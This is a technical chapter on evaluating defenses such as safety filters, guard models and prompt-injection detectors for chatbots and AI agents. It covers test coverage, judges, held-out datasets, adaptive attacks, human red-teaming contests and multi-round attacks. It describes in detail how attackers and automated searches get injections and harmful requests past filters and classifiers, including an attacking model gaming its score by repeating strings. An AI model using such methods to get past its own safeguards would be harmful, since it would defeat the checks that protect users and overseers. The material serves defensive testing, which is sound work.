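Changing one request in one way shows only whether a check recognizes that request in that form. A test set has to cover every attack goal and every perturbation family that matters, and include harmless inputs for comparison. The tester should define the goals, the criteria for success and the attacker's permitted changes before running the defense, because anyone who has seen the results may be tempted to redefine success or drop an inconvenient perturbation family.

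### Goals and a test of success

The tester states each attack goal as an outcome, not as a prompt. For the company's chatbot, one goal might be "the chatbot writes a message that a customer could mistake for one from their bank". Next to each goal, the tester writes what an output must contain to count as a success and gives a few borderline examples.

For an agent, software can often check the result, such as whether an email went to the attacker's address. A chatbot's answers are harder to judge. A common shortcut is to look for stock refusal phrases at the start of the answer and count everything else as a success. *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026) compared phrase matching with the guard model WildGuard on the same answers to unsafe prompts. For one model, phrase matching found refusals in 53.5% of the answers and WildGuard found them in 97.5%. If all other answers counted as successes,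 the attack success rate (ASR) would be 46.5% with phrase matching and 2.5% with WildGuard. Phrase matching can also miss successful attacks, because a harmful answer may begin with a warning, as *SoK* (2025), a review of attacks and defenses, points out.

A model judge can do better, but its verdict depends on what the tester shows it. *SoK* describes a test in which HarmBench's judge received the same saved outputs with either the original harmful request or the attacker's rewritten prompt, and the results differed by 71 to 87 percentage points. This doesn't show which verdicts were right, but to compare one family with another, the tester should give the judge the same written goal every time.

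The wording of an answer can also affect a judge's score. *D-Judge* (2026) describes a training set of 17,988 samples with rewritten answers that keep the meaning but raise or lower a judge's harmfulness score. It is therefore worth comparing the judge's labels with human labels on a sample of outputs that includes several rewordings of the same answer.

Harmless inputs need a different judge. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) explains that a guard model built to detect harmful content will correctly label the refusal of a harmless question "safe", and so miss that the system turned away someone it should have helped. Refusal detectors also make mistakes. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), one detector counted answers that directed the user to support services as engaging with a harmful request. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), the software recorded a non-refusal whenever the detector's output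 lacked the expected phrase, so a formatting error looked the same as a real answer. Testers should record formatting errors separately.

### The coverage table

The tester next turns the threat model into a list of what the attacker may change, including which texts the attacker controls, in which languages, at what length and over how many messages. Each permitted kind of change becomes a perturbation family. The tester then draws up a table with a row for each goal and a column for each family, and decides in advance how many variants each cell needs. Otherwise the easy columns fill up first, because a program can produce thousands of misspellings in the time a person needs to write one believable conversation.

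In the following invented example, a tester has tested the company's filter against five goals and six families. Each cell gives the number of successful attacks and the number tried.

| Goal | Misspelling | Paraphrase | Register | Language | Several turns | Inside a document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank message | 2/100 | 3/100 | 1/40 | 2/40 | 1/10 | 0/10 |
| Fake invoice | 1/100 | 2/100 | 0/40 | 1/40 | 1/10 | 1/10 |
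| Charity appeal | 2/100 | 4/100 | 1/40 | 2/40 | – | 1/10 |
| Product review | 1/100 | 2/100 | 1/40 | 1/40 | 0/10 | 0/10 |
| Job offer | 2/100 | 3/100 | 1/40 | 2/40 | 1/10 | 9/10 |

Of the 1,490 attacks, 48 succeeded, an ASR of 3.2%. Nine of the ten fake job offers inside a document succeeded, but they barely affect the average because the tester tried so few of them, compared with 500 misspellings. The average also doesn't show that nobody tested charity appeals spread over several turns. Giving each of the 29 filled cells equal weight raises the average to 6.6%, but still doesn't reveal either problem.

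The results from cells with ten variants are also weak evidence. An attack that works a quarter of the time would fail ten times in a row in about 6% of tests. The tester should fill the empty cell, add variants to the cells that have few, and publish the whole table. If a cell has to stay empty, the report should give the reason, because the gap is harmless if the attacker can't make that change but not if the tester ran out of time.

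Published test sets have similar gaps. In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) altered texts from five standard language tasks, such as judging a sentence's sentiment, and sorted the results into eleven families. Of the 55 combinations of task and family, 15 have no examples. The best model, DeBERTa, averaged 60.9% on the altered texts. Its accuracy was 74.9% on typos but only 22.8% on ANLI, a collection that people wrote to fool language models. ANLI supplied examples for just one of the five tasks, so the low score could partly reflect that task's difficulty. But DeBERTa scored 52% to 58% on that task across all families, which suggests that the human-written examples were hard even for that task.

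### Variants that keep the goal

Variants can come from people, fixed rules or language models. Wang and colleagues note that rules need experts to write them, and that people paid to write examples tend to take shortcuts, which limits variety. A model is fast, but it covers only the families the tester asks for. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026), which tests repairs to models that have given harmful answers, uses a model to write 19 variants of each harmful prompt. Ten are paraphrases, two are translations, and seven change the punctuation, capitals, spelling or grammar. All 19 alter words or characters, so they would leave the structural columns of a coverage table empty.

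Many automatically generated variants no longer mean the same thing as the original text. In *Adversarial GLUE*, five people read each example that had passed the automatic filters, and roughly 50–70% of these examples failed, a high rate for texts that had already passed a filter for similarity. The readers eliminated 30–40% because fewer than four of the five agreed on the answer, and another 20–30% because the majority gave a different answer from the original one. *Adversarial GLUE* is known for reporting a higher figure, that around 90% of its automatically generated examples either changed the meaning or misled human readers. But the automatic filters had removed 60–80% of the examples before anyone read them, mostly because they failed to fool other models or changed too many words.

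Those attacks predate modern chatbots, and newer generators may do better. *Beyond Fixed and Dynamic Prompts* (2025) reports that a model judge matched 86.59% of rewritten attacks to the right original from a list of 22. This figure is hard to interpret because the paper gives the sample size as 20, and 20 right-or-wrong verdicts can only produce multiples of 5%. The task is also fairly easy, since a rewritten attack can lose an essential detail and still resemble its original more than the other 21.

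There are three main ways to check that a variant keeps its goal, and each makes different mistakes.

| Check | Bad variants it may accept | Good variants it may reject |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | Fluent text that lacks a detail the raters don't know is essential | Text in a language, code or specialist vocabulary they can't read |
| Model judge | Text on the same subject that asks for something else | Unusual wording or structure that the judge misunderstands |
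| Running the variant on the undefended target system | Text that has lost the goal, if the model guesses what is missing | Text that the model understands but refuses, or can't yet handle |

Human raters need training and a clear standard. Wang and colleagues gave each candidate 20 practice examples with the right answers and kept only people who got at least 85% right. For security tests, raters also need to know the subject, because a layperson may not notice that a technical request has lost the part that made it dangerous.

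A model judge needs an equally specific rule. *DARWIN* (2026), which generates training examples for a guard model, tells its judge to drop a rewrite if the task changes, becomes vague, gains a new goal or moves from harmful to harmless or the reverse. A rewrite of a harmful request also can't add operational details, which would make it a different and possibly worse request. *D-Judge* checks whether each of two texts entails the other. Both directions matter because the original may entail a shortened text without the shortened text entailing the original. The method suits statements better than requests, so a tester might first convert a request into a statement of what the user wants.

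Running a variant without the defense gives the most direct evidence of whether it kept the attacker's goal. If the chatbot writes the fraudulent message, the variant almost certainly did. A failure is ambiguous, because the chatbot may have understood the request and refused it. Discarding every variant that fails would leave a test set suited only to the current target system, so it's better to keep the ones that people consider valid and mark them as currently ineffective.

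For a large test set, a model judge can check every variant while people check a random sample from each cell. The sample should include variants that the judge rejected. Otherwise, if the judge can't follow some kinds of variant, such as requests spread over several turns, it would remove them from the test set without anyone noticing.

### Harmless inputs with the same surface form

The tester makes every change applied to the forbidden requests to permitted requests as well, and records the results in a second coverage table. For example, a test that places forbidden requests inside stories or documents also needs permitted requests placed inside them.

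A test on ordinary prompts can badly underestimate how many harmless requests a defense blocks. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), two defenses refused fewer than 1% of ordinary prompts in reasoning, mathematics and programming. On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones, the undefended model refused 12.22%, and the two defenses raised that by 8.34 and 16.11 percentage points. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, found a more extreme case after telling a language model to act as a security analyst and look for prompt injections. The model flagged 93% of the injections and 18.9% of all harmless prompts, but it flagged 91.1% of the harmless emails from BIPIA, a dataset that hides injections in emails and other documents.

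XSTest contains 250 safe prompts, which might include a question about how to kill a computer process, and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. According to *CourtGuard* (2026), the pairing shows whether a system can distinguish intent or merely reacts to keywords. Earlier tests of language software, such as the contrast sets of Gardner and colleagues (2020) and HateCheck (2021), also compared similar texts that call for different verdicts.

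Safe and unsafe prompts need separate scores. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) reports that a model trained with fixed refusals refused 9.2% of XSTest's safe prompts and 76.0% of the unsafe ones.

XSTest mainly tests vocabulary, and *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) mentions that it may be getting too easy for the best models. *PatchBench* tests both structure and vocabulary by giving each harmful prompt ten harmless neighbors. Five keep the prompt's structure but replace the harmful intent, and five reuse its most alarming words in a harmless context. Canesse and colleagues tested four methods that alter a model's internal activity to stop it from answering harmful prompts. They found that a model could begin refusing many of the harmless neighbors while its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, remained almost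 unchanged.

*PatchBench* includes translations among the harmful variants but not among the harmless neighbors, so a repair that refused everything in another language would not lose any points. It also averages both kinds of harmless neighbor into one score. Separate scores would show whether the words or the structure triggered a refusal.

*Safety for Whom?* tests a model on 1,539 prompts that it should refuse and 1,539 matched counterparts that it should answer, all held back from training. Because the prompts are paired, a tester can also count how often the model gets both members of a pair right. A model that refuses everything or answers everything would never get both right.

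### Near-duplicates and unseen families

A hundred misspellings of one sentence provide much less evidence than a hundred different requests. Within each cell, the tester should remove variants that differ only trivially, using normalization to catch small character changes and embeddings plus a model judge to catch close paraphrases. All variants of one original request should go in either the development set or the final test, never both, or the developers will be tuning the defense on near-copies of the test. Wang and colleagues split the original sentences into two groups and put each altered version in the same group as its original.

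Public test sets are especially easy to reuse by accident. *The Tokens Strike Back* acknowledges that its XSTest results include safe prompts also used for calibration. A tester who publishes a new set should therefore keep part of it private.

Splitting the requests still leaves every perturbation family in both the development and test sets. To find out how a defense handles an unfamiliar kind of change, the tester must withhold whole families from the developers. CAISI instead used held-out AgentDojo tasks to test whether the same attacks worked on new tasks.

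Research on image classifiers provides a precedent. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers to withstand an attack that changes every pixel by a small amount, then tested them on that attack and six others, including simulated fog and snow. When they strengthened the training attack from 4 to 16 units, the score against the familiar attack rose from 72.1 to 89.1, so the stronger training would have looked better if they had tested only on that attack. But the average score against the six unfamiliar attacks fell from 42.3 to 37.5.

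A 2023 version of the work, by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, has nineteen attacks, eight for testing and eleven that developers may use to tune their defenses. The team also checked with human participants that the altered pictures still showed the same things. The main score is the average accuracy over the eight test attacks. Like the average of a coverage table, it can hide failure against a particular attack. One large classifier, ConvNeXt-V2, averaged 19.2%, but scored 39.1% against an attack that warps the picture and 0% against one that exploits JPEG compression.

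### Leaving out a whole dataset

Even an unseen test prompt can be too similar to the training data if both come from the same source. Fomin tested this with 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The prompts include harmful requests, jailbreaks, injections in documents and attempts to extract a password, along with ordinary instructions and office emails. Fomin used a logistic regression classifier, like the one described for embeddings, but trained it on a language model's internal activations as the model processed each prompt.

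The main measure is the *area under the ROC curve*, or AUC. The ROC curve plots the share of attacks detected against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt gets a higher score s than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half:

AUC = P( s(malicious) > s(harmless) ) + ½ · P( s(malicious) = s(harmless) )

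Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC doesn't show how well any particular threshold works.

Fomin first used *cross-validation*, which splits the mixed collection into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four, so every dataset appears in both training and test. *Leave-one-dataset-out* testing instead trains the classifier on all the datasets except one, tests it on that one, and repeats this for each dataset. Two datasets with the same password task counted as one, which left 17 datasets.

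| Language model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

On Llama, the classifier ranked 0.4% of the pairs wrongly in cross-validation, but 8.8% when it had not trained on the dataset. An ordinary held-out test set did not reveal this weakness. The classifier's AUC on that set was 0.997 because the prompts came from the same sources as the training data.

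Part of the drop may come from pooling. The leave-one-dataset-out figure combines results from 17 separately trained classifiers, whose scores may fall in different ranges, and the best threshold varied from 0.01 to 0.73 between datasets. But the classifiers also failed badly within individual datasets. Among those with both malicious and harmless prompts, AUC ranged from 0.655 to 0.994.

Detection rates also differ widely across datasets and classifiers, which the overall figure does not show. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the Llama classifier detected 90.8% of the harmful requests in AdvBench when it had not trained on that dataset, but only 42.8% of those in HarmBench. It detected 98.9% of the injections in InjecAgent, a dataset of attacks on agents, while the classifier built on the smaller Qwen model detected none.

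### Dataset shortcuts and failed remedies

A *dataset shortcut* is a feature that helps a classifier because it reveals where a prompt came from. Of the 17 datasets, six contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones. For example, a classifier that learns to recognize the format of the Enron office emails can label them all harmless without learning anything about attacks. The source is easy to recognize, since a separate classifier identified the right dataset 96.6% of the time, compared with a baseline of 5.6%. The problem also affects datasets that contain both classes, and the average gap on five of these was still 12.5 percentage points.

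To look for shortcuts, Fomin used a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks a model's activations into features that people can interpret more easily. Let w be the weight of a feature in the full classifier and w₋ᵢ its weight after retraining without dataset *i*. The feature's *retention* is the smallest ratio over all the datasets:

retention = minᵢ ( w₋ᵢ / w )

A retention near 1 means the feature keeps its weight whichever dataset is left out. A low or negative value means its usefulness depends on one of the datasets. With a cutoff of 0.5, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features were shortcuts on Llama, and 22 were on Gemma. On Llama, the share ranges from 14% to 56% for cutoffs between 0.3 and 0.7.

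Six of Llama's 14 shortcuts fired much more often on malicious prompts than on harmless ones, so they would have looked useful in a simple comparison of the two groups. But deleting all 14 lowered the average AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

Seven attempts to close the gap also failed. The table gives the change in the leave-one-dataset-out result, on Llama except where noted.

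| Remedy | Change, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Training that penalizes features that reveal the dataset | +0.4 |
| Removing the 16 directions that best predict the dataset | −1.75 |
| Giving prompts from large datasets less weight | −1.0 |
| The same, with a milder adjustment | −0.5 |
| Balancing the attack categories | −0.8 |
| Balancing malicious and harmless prompts | −0.1 to 0 |
| Deleting the shortcut features (Gemma) | +0.7 |

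Removing the directions that predict the dataset was the most informative failure. It raised the result for one set of email injections by 21.4 points and lowered it for InjecAgent by 34.4. Removing random directions had almost no effect. This suggests that some of the information that identifies a dataset also helps identify attacks. Fomin did not try every setting, and the penalty method was unstable between runs, so a better version of one of these remedies might still work.

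### Holding out datasets or categories

Leaving out one dataset tests whether a check can detect a familiar kind of attack from a new source. Fomin left out entire categories to test the check on unfamiliar kinds of attack.

| Category | Accuracy, one dataset left out | Accuracy, whole category left out |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Injections in documents or tool results | 62.3% | 61.6% |
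| Harmless prompts | 94.2% | 90.5% |

A plausible explanation for the large drop for harmful requests is that AdvBench and HarmBench are similar, so the classifier can still learn from one when the other is missing. The smaller differences are less reliable. For injections, this comparison reports 62.3% accuracy with one dataset left out, but the paper's main results imply about 68%.

A category average can hide as much as an overall average, as the results for AdvBench and HarmBench show. It therefore makes sense to hold out both datasets and categories, and to report each dataset separately. Holding out data doesn't help much if the sources are too similar. Fomin found that 10.5% of the prompts, all of them harmless, were exact duplicates across datasets. When one dataset is left out, copies of its prompts can remain in the training data, so removing duplicates would probably widen the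 gap.

Existing products also perform unevenly across categories. With both systems set to flag 3.0% of harmless prompts, Llama Guard detected 97.4% of harmful requests and 27.4% of injections in documents, while Fomin's classifier detected 63.9% of the requests and 60.4% of the injections. Llama Guard's developers built it for harmful requests, so its low score on injections isn't surprising, but a company that chose it for its score on harmful requests could easily overlook that weakness.

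Leaving out each dataset in turn requires retraining the check each time. That takes minutes for logistic regression but may take too much compute for a large guard model, and a customer can't retrain a commercial product. In those cases, the tester can write new requests or use a dataset that appeared after the check's release, and compare the check's score on them with the developer's published score.

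## Attacking the defense with knowledge of how it works

Even when a test set holds out whole perturbation families and datasets, the tester finishes it before seeing how the defense responds, as with a list of old jailbreaks. Suppose the filter blocks a fake job offer written as a memo but passes one laid out as a table. A tester with a fixed set records one successful attack and moves on, but an attacker would try more tables, put other requests in them, and combine them with anything else that had worked.

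An adaptive attack uses knowledge of how the defense works, so most of its attempts target the defense's weaknesses. The fixed set of perturbations is still useful because its coverage table shows where to begin.

### Access, objective and budget

The evaluator first decides what the attacker can see. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. With *white-box* access, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute how any change to the input affects the output. At the middle level, the attacker doesn't have the weights but can submit inputs and see the probabilities behind each output. At the lowest level, the attacker sees only the final text or verdict. At any of these levels, the evaluator can also tell the attacker how the defense works. In some experiments, Nasr and colleagues gave the attacking model the methods section of the paper that proposed the defense.

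The next choice is the objective. An attack on a filter has to do two things at once:

success(x) = pass(x) · reach(x)

Here pass(x) is 1 if the filter lets input x through, and reach(x) is 1 if the target system then does what the attacker wants. This yes-or-no result is right for the final count but gives a search almost no guidance, because nearly every early attempt scores 0. Testers therefore use a graded score during the search, and a badly designed one can make the attack fail.

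Suppose g(x) measures progress toward the goal from 0 to 1, and d(x) is the filter's estimated probability of harm. The filter blocks x when d(x) is above 0.9. A tester might subtract d(x) from g(x).

| Candidate | g | d | g − d | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small talk about banks | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.10 | Passes, but achieves nothing |
| Reworded request | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 | Passes and gets the fraudulent message |

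A search that maximizes g − d would keep the small talk and discard the successful attack. Even a perfect search would fail, because the highest-scoring input isn't a successful attack. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) call such a score inconsistent in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* and found the problem in several published evaluations. Subtracting a penalty only when d is above 0.9 helps here, because the small talk then scores 0.10 and the successful attack scores 0.90.

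Real scores have similar flaws. For one of their attack programs, Shi and colleagues compared the average log-probability of the attacker's intended tool call with that of a refusal. This average could be high even when the model was very unlikely to produce the token that starts the call. It also penalized differences in spacing or quotation marks that would not have stopped the attack. For TAP, which has access only to the model's output, the team counted the edits needed to turn that output into the intended call.

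A search can also raise its score in ways that reveal nothing about the defense. In one experiment by Nasr and colleagues, the attacking model could choose which phrase to make the target print. It learned to repeat a string many times, which raised the score because language models tend to continue repetitions. The team checked all its reported attacks by hand to rule out such cases.

Finally, the evaluator sets a budget of queries, restarts and working hours. Stopping early can make a weak defense look strong. The same team's attack on the defense Data Sentinel made little progress at first, then found a few partly successful inputs and improved rapidly.

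### Four ways to search

Nasr and colleagues describe most adaptive attacks as a loop in which the attacker proposes candidates, scores them against the defended system, selects the promising ones, and updates the method for proposing new ones. The main kinds of attack carry out these steps differently.

*Gradient methods* calculate which changes to the input would bring the output closer to the attacker's target. They work well on images, where a pixel can change by a tiny amount. Text consists of separate tokens, so the program has to round each calculated change to an actual token, which may not have the predicted effect. *Reinforcement learning* trains a language model to write attacks, adjusting its weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. *Search methods* leave the attacking model unchanged but show it earlier attempts with their scores and ask for better ones. People can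 also find attacks by trial and error.

| Method | Access | Cost in published work | Reliability on text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Usually the model's weights | About 256,000 queries for one 20-token string | Poor in general, though it had an attack success rate (ASR) of 96% against one defense |
| Reinforcement learning | Outputs and a score, here based partly on token probabilities | 32 sessions of five attempts for each sample, plus training | High against the defenses tested, but it can exploit the score |
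| Search | Outputs, plus any scores available | Up to 800 queries per case, with medians of 13 to 110 for successful cases | High on most defenses, but results vary between runs |
| People | A text box and a view of the result | $20,000 in prizes for a contest with over 500 participants | Highest as a group, but individuals vary and the work is hard to repeat |

The gradient figure comes from the standard setting of GCG, a method that takes 500 steps with 512 queries each. The other figures come from experiments by Nasr and colleagues, who generally recommend methods that work directly on text. A search program is probably the best starting point for a company testing its own filter, because it needs little access and works with different defenses. The tester still has to define the score and decide what feedback the attacker gets.

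### Three rounds of broken image defenses

Researchers learned how hard it is to test defenses this way from work on *adversarial examples*. In image recognition, these are pictures altered so slightly that a person sees no difference but a classifier mislabels them.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) examined ten methods for detecting altered pictures, proposed in seven papers over the previous year. Such a detector is the closest image equivalent of a text filter. Many of the ten missed altered pictures even when the attacker didn't know about the detector, and Carlini and Wagner broke all ten by choosing a suitable objective for each. The detectors relied on properties that their designers believed every altered picture had, but an attacker who included the detector in the objective could find altered pictures without those properties. An attack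 that targets only the classifier therefore can't show that a detector is robust.

A year later, designers were using stronger attacks in their own tests, but the attacks often failed for technical reasons. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) studied nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. Their designers claimed that all nine could withstand attackers with white-box access, but gave no mathematical proof. Seven worked by making the gradient useless, for example by adding a step that has no gradient or by changing the picture at random. Altered pictures that fooled the classifier still existed, but the standard attack could no longer find them.

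The team replaced steps that had no gradient with smooth approximations when calculating the attack's direction, and averaged over many random draws when the defense was random. These attacks broke six of the seven defenses completely and the seventh partially. One defense rescaled and padded each picture at random. Its designers had reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and dismissed a stronger one as computationally impossible. Averaging over the random changes reduced accuracy to 0%.

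The two remaining defenses trained the classifier on attacks generated as training went on, and the team could not reduce their claimed accuracy. One still classified 47% of the attacked pictures correctly and the other 15%, even though the attacker was allowed a smaller change in the second case. These results are far from complete protection, but they show that an adaptive evaluation can also confirm a defense's claims.

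By 2020, nearly all newly published defenses came with an adaptive evaluation, compared with about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues selected thirteen defenses, nearly all of which had been evaluated this way, and circumvented every one without new techniques. The defenses' designers had often reused an attack that defeated an earlier defense without adapting it to their own, or had built a complicated attack that was hard to debug. The successful attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers and often targeted only the one or two components that a defense depended on.

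The team chose the thirteen defenses to illustrate different ideas, so the count isn't a failure rate for all defenses of the period. Their stated aim was to show that the evaluations were inadequate, and some of the underlying ideas may still have merit. But the result means that the statement "we tested an adaptive attack" is weak evidence unless the tester describes how they adapted the attack.

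Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have defeated all thirteen defenses. Language models have since weakened that conclusion for text. Nasr and colleagues' search program beat most of its targets without having its settings tuned, because the attacking model could use the feedback to change its approach. People still chose which kind of attack to use on each defense and how to score it.

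### Signs that the attack has failed

When an attack finds nothing, either the defense is strong or the attack is bad. Athalye and colleagues list five signs of a bad attack. All five follow from the fact that more freedom or information can't make an attacker's best possible attack worse. The table's right-hand column adapts each sign to the chatbot's filter.

| Sign in an image test | Equivalent for a text filter |
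|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats one that takes many steps | First drafts succeed more often than the results of 50 revisions |
| An attack without access to the model beats one with full access | Attacks built without the filter beat attacks built against it |
| An attack with no limit on the changes succeeds less than 100% of the time | The search fails even when it has only half of the task to do |
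| Random sampling finds successes that the attack misses | Random rewordings get through, but the search finds none |
| A higher limit on the changes does not raise the success rate | Allowing longer texts or more perturbation families makes no difference |

The third sign is called the *unbounded-attack check*. An attacker who can change a picture of a dog without limit can replace it with a picture of a cat, so every classifier must fail. An attack that doesn't succeed 100% of the time under these conditions has a fault.

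Text has no such limit to remove, but the tester can check each part of the objective separately. The search should easily find text that passes the filter when the text doesn't have to reach the goal, and it should find text that reaches the goal when the filter is off. If the search can't do one of these alone, its failure to do both is weak evidence that the filter works. For example, the search by Nasr and colleagues had a success rate of only 75% on the undefended GPT-5 Mini, so its lower rates on defended versions of that model may partly reflect a weak attack.

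The second sign appeared in a paper that Athalye and colleagues reexamined. The defense's designers reported 80% accuracy under a direct attack, but 67% on pictures that an attacker had prepared using a different model. The direct attack was evidently missing pictures that could fool the defended model. A better direct attack lowered accuracy to 30%.

The same sign appears in the Gemini tests described earlier, where adaptive attacks matched or beat reused ones in only 16 of 24 combinations. In two of the other eight, reused attacks did better by a single test case out of 500. The remaining six had larger differences, two for each of three defenses: paraphrasing, the perplexity filter, and a classifier that reads the retrieved data together with the model's response.

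The next table gives the highest ASR that any of the three programs achieved against each defense.

| Defense on Gemini 2.0 | Best reused injection | Best adaptive injection |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of injections in the prompt | 67.6% | 98.4% |
| Spotlighting | 75.2% | 82.4% |
| Paraphrasing the retrieved data | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| Warning after the retrieved data | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| Perplexity filter | 99.8% | 75.0% |
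| Model checks its own response | 44.2% | 66.2% |
| Classifier reads the retrieved data and the response | 68.2% | 14.8% |
| Classifier reads the user's request and the response | 0.4% | 3.0% |

For six of the eight defenses, the best adaptive injection beat the best reused one. But an evaluation that relies on adaptive attacks alone can go badly wrong. Against the classifier that reads the retrieved data, the best adaptive injection succeeded 14.8% of the time, which would make the classifier one of the three best defenses, but a reused injection succeeded 68.2% of the time. That injection came from Actor-Critic, which reached its best result after about 58,000 queries to the undefended model. When Actor-Critic attacked the defended model directly, its best injection took about 115,000 queries to find and succeeded 5.0% of the time.

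Poor feedback from the defense may explain this. Shi and colleagues suspect the same cause in the other reversals. A tester who runs both kinds of attack should count a case as broken if either kind succeeds.

The evidence is stronger for the classifier that reads only the user's request and the model's response, because both kinds of attack failed against it. A plausible reason is that this classifier never receives the attacker's text, so an attacker can influence it only through the model's response. The team cautions that its classifiers probably suit the simple attacks in these tests, which needed one extra tool call, and may do worse against longer attacks.

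A success rate that stops rising as the number of queries grows needs a similar check. In the search by Nasr and colleagues, the rate usually leveled off after 100 to 200 queries. If it levels off near 100%, there is little left to find, but if it levels off at 20%, the search may be stuck producing variations of one bad idea. Restarting the search from different first attempts, or with a different attacking model, can show whether it is stuck.

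### Planting a known weakness

These signs all depend on the evaluator noticing something odd in the results. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues proposed a more direct test in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022). They put a weakness into a copy of the defense and check whether the attack finds it. For an image classifier, the test works as follows.

1. Take a test picture and the maximum change that the threat model allows.
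2. Make many copies with smaller random changes, called inner copies, and at least one copy with exactly the maximum change, called a boundary copy.
3. Keep the defended classifier except for its last layer. Train a new last layer to tell the inner copies from the boundary copies. If it separates them perfectly, each boundary copy is a permitted change that alters the verdict, so a successful attack must exist. If it can't, skip this picture.
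4. Run the original attack on the modified classifier without telling it where the boundary copies are, and record whether it finds any permitted change that alters the verdict.
5. Try about as many random changes as the attack made queries, and record whether any of them succeeds.

The tester repeats this for many pictures. The attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of them and clearly beats random guessing. If random changes succeed almost as often, the planted weakness is too easy to find. The team recommends starting with the hardest possible version of the test and making it easier until the attack nearly always succeeds. An attack that never reaches that level fails the test.

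A defense with a detector needs two versions of the test. In the regular version, the planted picture changes the classifier's output and evades the detector. But an attack that ignores the detector could pass this version if the detector rarely flags the pictures in the test. The inverted version therefore requires the attack to find a picture that the detector flags. Only an attack that takes the detector into account should pass both.

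Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen published defenses, and eleven evaluations failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defenses. The other two had no known break, so they were a real trial of the method. In one evaluation, the attack found the planted weakness only 4% of the time. The team traced this to a programming error that let the classifier's behavior change during the attack. After they fixed it and gave the attack more steps, the attack found the weakness every time and reduced the real defense's accuracy from 60.15% to 1% or less.

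The attack in the other evaluation ignored the defense's detector and scored 26% on the regular test and 63% on the inverted one. A new attack that targeted both parts scored 99% and cut the defense's accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack worked, but the designers had called it with the wrong labels, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes instead of causing them. In the other, random changes succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy. Conversely, four of the improved attacks failed the test even though they had broken the defenses they targeted. So if an attack fails the test, its failure to break a defense would be poor evidence that the defense is strong, but the test result doesn't show whether the defense is strong or weak.

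The method must be adapted for other kinds of defense, and the team expects designers to develop their own versions. For the chatbot's filter, a tester could choose a wording that the filter blocks but that works on the unprotected chatbot, then make a copy of the filter that lets through this wording and others close to it. The attackers, whether people or programs, get the copy without being told about the exception. If they can't find it within the planned budget, their failure to get past the real filter is little evidence that it is secure. The tester can make the exception smaller to make the test harder, and use random rewordings as a baseline.

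### People against automated search

Even a search that passes such a test may miss attacks that people find. In the contest run by Nasr and colleagues, contestants collectively beat all 29 shared scenarios, while the search beat 69% of them.

The comparison favors the contestants in one important way, because it counts a scenario as beaten if any of them succeeded. Up to several hundred people tried each scenario, while the search had a single run with no restarts. If 100 people each had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 99% of the time. The team expects the search to do considerably better with several independent runs.

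The gap between people and the automated search is smaller when people are compared individually. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best beat 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. People may have put more effort into some scenarios than others. The results therefore show that a large group competing for prizes can find attacks that one automated run misses, but not that a typical human tester is better than a program.

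The two also had different information. Contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it ran, but the organizers didn't tell them that a defense might be present. Nasr and colleagues recommend that AI companies give human testers full details of the defense. They also advise researchers to attack their own defense by hand, since its designers are often best placed to spot its weaknesses. Finally, they recommend releasing the defense in a form that others can easily try.

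The share of contest entries that succeeded is a poor measure of a defense. For one pair of tasks on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of entries succeeded without a defense and 23.8% succeeded with the PromptGuard filter installed. The filter probably didn't make the agent easier to attack. Contestants faced the same pair of tasks with and without the filter, so they may have reused what they learned from one version in the other.

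### Attacks over fifteen rounds

The number of attempts can matter even when both sides are language models. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) presents a benchmark of 21 scenarios in which one model attacks another for up to 15 rounds. The attacker sees the earlier responses and can change its approach, but the defender treats each message as the start of a new conversation. The study tested each of three attacking models against each of three defending models five times per scenario, for a total of 945 battles.

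The attack success rate (ASR) was 0–1% after the first round. After 15 rounds, it was 8.3–19.0% in the version of the paper presented at ICML 2026 and 7.9–16.8% in a version from July 2026. All three defenders would have appeared almost perfectly secure in a benchmark that stopped after one message.

Some of this rise could come from repetition alone. If each round had an independent 1% chance of success, 15 rounds would succeed 14% of the time even if the attacker learned nothing:

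1 − 0.99¹⁵ ≈ 14%

To measure how much adapting helps, a tester has to compare 15 rounds with feedback to 15 separate first attempts without it. The July version also reports controls of this kind, on the history and the defender's state. The distinction matters less for a company, because a real attacker can use both repetition and feedback.

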